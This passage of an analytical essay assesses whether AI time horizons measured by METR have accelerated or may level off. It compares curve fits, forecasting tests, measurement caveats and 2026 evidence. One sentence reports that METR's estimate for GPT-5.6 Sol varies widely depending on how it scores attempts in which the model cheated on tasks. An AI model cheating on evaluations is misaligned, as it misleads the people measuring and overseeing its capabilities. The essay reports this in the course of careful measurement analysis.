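Some of the change comes from the revised task suite, which lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, making the recent line steeper. But the new tasks can't explain the gap between 196 and 89 days, since both figures come from the revised suite. METR later corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. That correction would lengthen the 89 days by only about five.

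R-squared would not have revealed this. Suppose horizons had doubled every 207 days from early 2019 to the end of 2023, then every 89 days for the next two years. The earlier formula for a broken trend gives an R-squared of about 0.96 for a single line fitted to evenly spaced, noise-free data. The growth rate could therefore more than double while R-squared stayed at the level that METR called a very good fit.

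The R-squared of a single line can't show that an acceleration is real, because the line has only one slope. The website Aigazine suggests that it can, citing an R-squared of 0.93 for METR's trend from 2023 to 2026 as a sign that the acceleration isn't noise. That value is lower than the 0.96 for the original six-year record mainly because it covers only three years. If points typically scatter around the trend by a factor of about 1.6, the earlier formula for a noisy exponential gives roughly 0.96 for six years and 0.93 for three.

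*METR Time Horizons* estimates that growth sped up from roughly threefold to tenfold a year, but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. It reasons that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of their computing power, it can't keep growing faster than the total. In 2025, METR had raised a similar possibility, that training models to act as agents was a one-time gain. Such an argument is more useful than the fit because it gives forecasters something to monitor.

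### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A better test of the acceleration is to check which curve forecasts best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures:

- METR's time horizon, on a log scale.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
- An index of mathematics benchmarks.
- An index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

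Epoch AI used an expanding-window test to compare eight curves, scoring each mainly by its typical error over the next six months. They included a straight line, a broken trend, several curves that bend upward and a "reasoning split", which has one line for ordinary language models and another for reasoning models. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering and began to appear in late 2024.

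Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models a one-off jump followed by growth two to three times as fast, forecast best across those three. Several upward-bending curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The conclusion held when Epoch AI carried the best score forward between releases, which avoids the problem with series made only of records.

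WeirdML was the only measure that a single straight line forecast best. This benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

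The comparison was better at detecting acceleration than a slowdown. None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, and Epoch AI didn't allow the quadratic to bend downward. Only the broken trend and the reasoning split could have shown slower growth. This limitation matters little for the period covered, because curves that bend upward wouldn't have forecast well if growth had been slowing. Forecasters who repeat the test to look for a slowdown should add a logistic curve.

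### A sigmoid with its inflection in June 2025

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a logistic curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. They found an inflection point on 6 June 2025. If that were right, growth would already have fallen below half its starting rate when they published in February 2026.

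They compared five curves by mean squared error. The last column below shows the square root of that error, which is a typical error in minutes if the horizons are in minutes.

| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error | Typical error (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Raw horizons | 27 | 5 |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | Success on tasks | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 | 18 |
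| Two-part model with splines | Success on tasks | 512 | 23 |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Success on tasks | 2,875 | 54 |

The sigmoid's error is much lower, but that error is measured on raw horizons, and Ge and colleagues fitted the sigmoid to minimise it. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. An exponential had the same disadvantage in Kang and colleagues' study of scientific knowledge. METR's exponential would get the same score if it missed one recent model's horizon by 71 minutes and matched the other 14 exactly.

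The bottom row shows how much the fitting method matters. The two-part model with exponentials has more than eight times the error of METR's curve. Because the model includes that curve as a special case, its error could not be larger if both were fitted to minimise the same error.

Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison "is not fair" because the curves minimise different errors, and that their models have more parameters and are not tested on new data. They say they aim to show that a plateau is plausible, not that one is happening.

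They don't state the ceiling of their sigmoid, but it must be twice the horizon at the inflection point. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's horizons at the time as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Those models came out in April and July 2025, so interpolating between them gives a horizon of about 1 hour 43 minutes at the inflection point on 6 June, and a ceiling of roughly 3.4 hours.

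| Model | Task suite | Time horizon | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Revised | about 12 h | 3.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Revised | at least 16 h | at least 4.7 |

METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5 before the paper came out. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so it doesn't refute the ceiling by itself, but the later models do. Even if we raise the ceiling by 55% to allow for the revised tasks, as for GPT-5, it is only 5.3 hours, less than half the horizon of Opus 4.6. The paper is probably the early 2026 analysis Scott Alexander had in mind when he wrote that the next model contradicted a forecast of levelling off.

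The sigmoid also fits the earliest models poorly, though the raw errors there are too small to show it. A logistic curve with this ceiling and inflection date that passes through o1's 39 minutes in December 2024 must double about every 88 days early on. Extended back to GPT-2, it gives a horizon of about 0.00015 seconds, when the actual horizon was 2 seconds, over 10,000 times as long. This error adds only 0.001 to the total squared error on the raw scale, but it would be by far the largest residual in the record on a log scale.

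#### The two-part model

Ge and colleagues make a more serious proposal with their two-part model. They suggest that an AI model's horizon is the product of its basic ability and a boost from reasoning, each with its own sigmoid. The product can look exponential for a long time, as in Singh and colleagues' account of successive designs. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Under this model, growth then ends unless there is another breakthrough.

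To analyse this idea mathematically, they study a simplified version, a product of $k$ sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points:

$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-i\alpha)}}$$

In this version, the growth rate is the sum of each sigmoid's remaining share of its ceiling. The rate starts at $k$, falls by about 1 as each technology matures and ends at zero. Growth can therefore only slow down, but METR's horizons grew faster after 2024. In the fitted model, the boost from reasoning starts near zero, so its arrival can raise the growth rate.

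The fitted model stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levels off. Extending that trend from GPT-5 gives a horizon of about 7 hours for July, or 11 hours on the revised tasks. Opus 4.6 had already reached 12 hours in February. The model's dates and levels were therefore too pessimistic, but its central claim, that growth depends on further breakthroughs, could still be right.

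### Four shapes that fit equally well

An online post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, replaces METR's two steps with a single Bayesian model of the same data. The model estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every AI model at the same time. The post fits four versions of it, each with ability following a different path over time.

All four predicted held-out results about equally well, but they gave very different forecasts for two thresholds, a horizon of one month of work and one of 125 years. The author relates the 125-year threshold to a forecast of fully automated programming.

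| Path of ability | Reaches one month | Reaches 125 years | 95% interval for 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (exponential horizons) | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The interval for each curve is only two to four years wide, but it assumes that the curve is correct. The data barely favour one curve over another, so the choice between "December 2029" and "almost never" comes from the forecaster's prior beliefs.

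A METR researcher replied that the analysis used only the revised suite, which covers fairly recent models, and that data back to 2019 would probably favour the straight line or a slightly accelerating power law. The author refitted the curves to all the data, and the differences in fit shrank further, though every smooth curve fit poorly around a bend in the record at about the time of the first reasoning models. The author didn't try a trend with a break in it, because the statistical models took too long to run.

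This helps reconcile the post with Epoch AI's result. Epoch AI's best forecasts came from two lines with different slopes, an option the Bayesian comparison didn't include. The revised suite's record also begins around the time of the bend, so most of it comes from the faster period, which looks fairly straight by itself.

The replies also disputed the post's claim that METR's horizons for 80% success are about ten times too long. The post's author argued that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and that the hard ones pull down the average. METR's researcher answered that its method already accounts for much of this variation. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and got 80% horizons longer than METR's. He suspected that the post's model mixed tasks that people had timed with tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The post's author calculated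 that the correction would shift forecasts of exponential growth by about two years at most, since it lowers the whole line without changing its slope much.

### Does the method make the line straight?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs. If that assumption is wrong, the shape of the trend partly reflects the choice of tasks and the conversion to human time. The trend could then bend even though ability is improving steadily, or hide a real change in pace.

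*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate human time to AI difficulty, with data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The Bayesian post had examined the same relationship and concluded that a straight line was adequate, so analysts disagree on how serious the problem is.

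If Fithian is right, METR's chart exaggerates progress in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were passing through the flat range. The flat range wouldn't account for the fast growth that followed, because all of that growth was above it. On the original tasks, the horizon rose from 39 minutes for o1 to 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 in just under a year, doubling about every four months. Correcting for the flat range would make the acceleration look larger, because it would lower the estimate of earlier growth.

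Errors in the human times could also cause distortion. An error that makes every task look twice as long would double every horizon without changing the slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human times and the attempts in which people failed. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

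An error that grows with task length would change the slope. Suppose METR has the length of 15-minute tasks right, but its "eight-hour" tasks really take four hours. METR would then measure five doublings, from 15 minutes to eight hours, when the true number was four. If it calculated a doubling time of 89 days, the true figure would be about 111 days.

One of the METR paper's main authors explained in January 2026 that METR has no human times for most of its longest tasks. A colleague warned that METR could therefore be misjudging the acceleration in 2025. METR may also have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test. The high R-squared doesn't rule out either problem, because an error that grows steadily with the logarithm of task length leaves the line exactly as straight.

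### Why a slowdown would be hard to see

By early 2026, the best models were close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. The revised suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In March 2026, METR examined how much its results depend on analysis choices, using Opus 4.6 as the main example.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
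| Adjusting for noise in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7.2 hours |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for noise | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, giving the model a better record oddly shortens its horizon, because of the shape of METR's success curve. When a strong model fails a few very easy tasks, the curve has to become shallower to fit them, so it also falls more slowly on long tasks. With no tasks over 30 hours to constrain the curve there, the point where success falls to 50% moves to longer tasks.

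The range from 5.3 to 12 hours is 1.2 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, reasonable choices of method can shift a model's estimate by nearly five months of progress. METR considers task selection an even larger source of uncertainty.

Wide error bars make a short stall nearly impossible to confirm from a single model. If horizons had been doubling every four months and then stopped growing for eight, the next model's horizon would be a quarter of what the trend predicts. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 4.2 times its estimate, so an interval that wide would still include the old trend. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error.

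The problem soon got worse with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate, published in June 2026, runs from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. That range spans 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of growth. The low end would mean no progress since February, and the high end would be far above any trend in the earlier table.

When models can answer nearly every question on a test scored in percentages, scores bunch up near 100% and progress seems to slow. But a model that completes nearly every task can have an almost unlimited time horizon. A slowdown therefore might not neatly flatten METR's chart, and might instead be hidden among estimates that are both very high and very uncertain.

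### The evidence from November 2026

METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review.

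Models did worse where the work required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A slowdown would be easier to detect with the longer tasks, but METR estimated how long people would need for them, so the doubts about untimed tasks remain.

Other figures suggest faster growth. METR spent several weeks inside the AI company Anthropic, with access to results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most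 of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone would also fit a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters for forecasts because growth returns to its old rate after a single jump, whereas a steeper slope widens the gap from the old trend every year.

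OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024.

Results from everyday work are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. If METR's success curve applies to these figures, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months.

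For 80% success, the same calculation shows the horizon rising only from about 13 to 16 minutes. This agrees with Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts from METR's chart implied. The calculation is rough, since it uses two success rates per month and extends the curve to much shorter tasks. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved. But it shows that growth in the same data can be fast at one level of reliability and slow at another, so a forecaster has to choose which level to track before asking whether progress has slowed.
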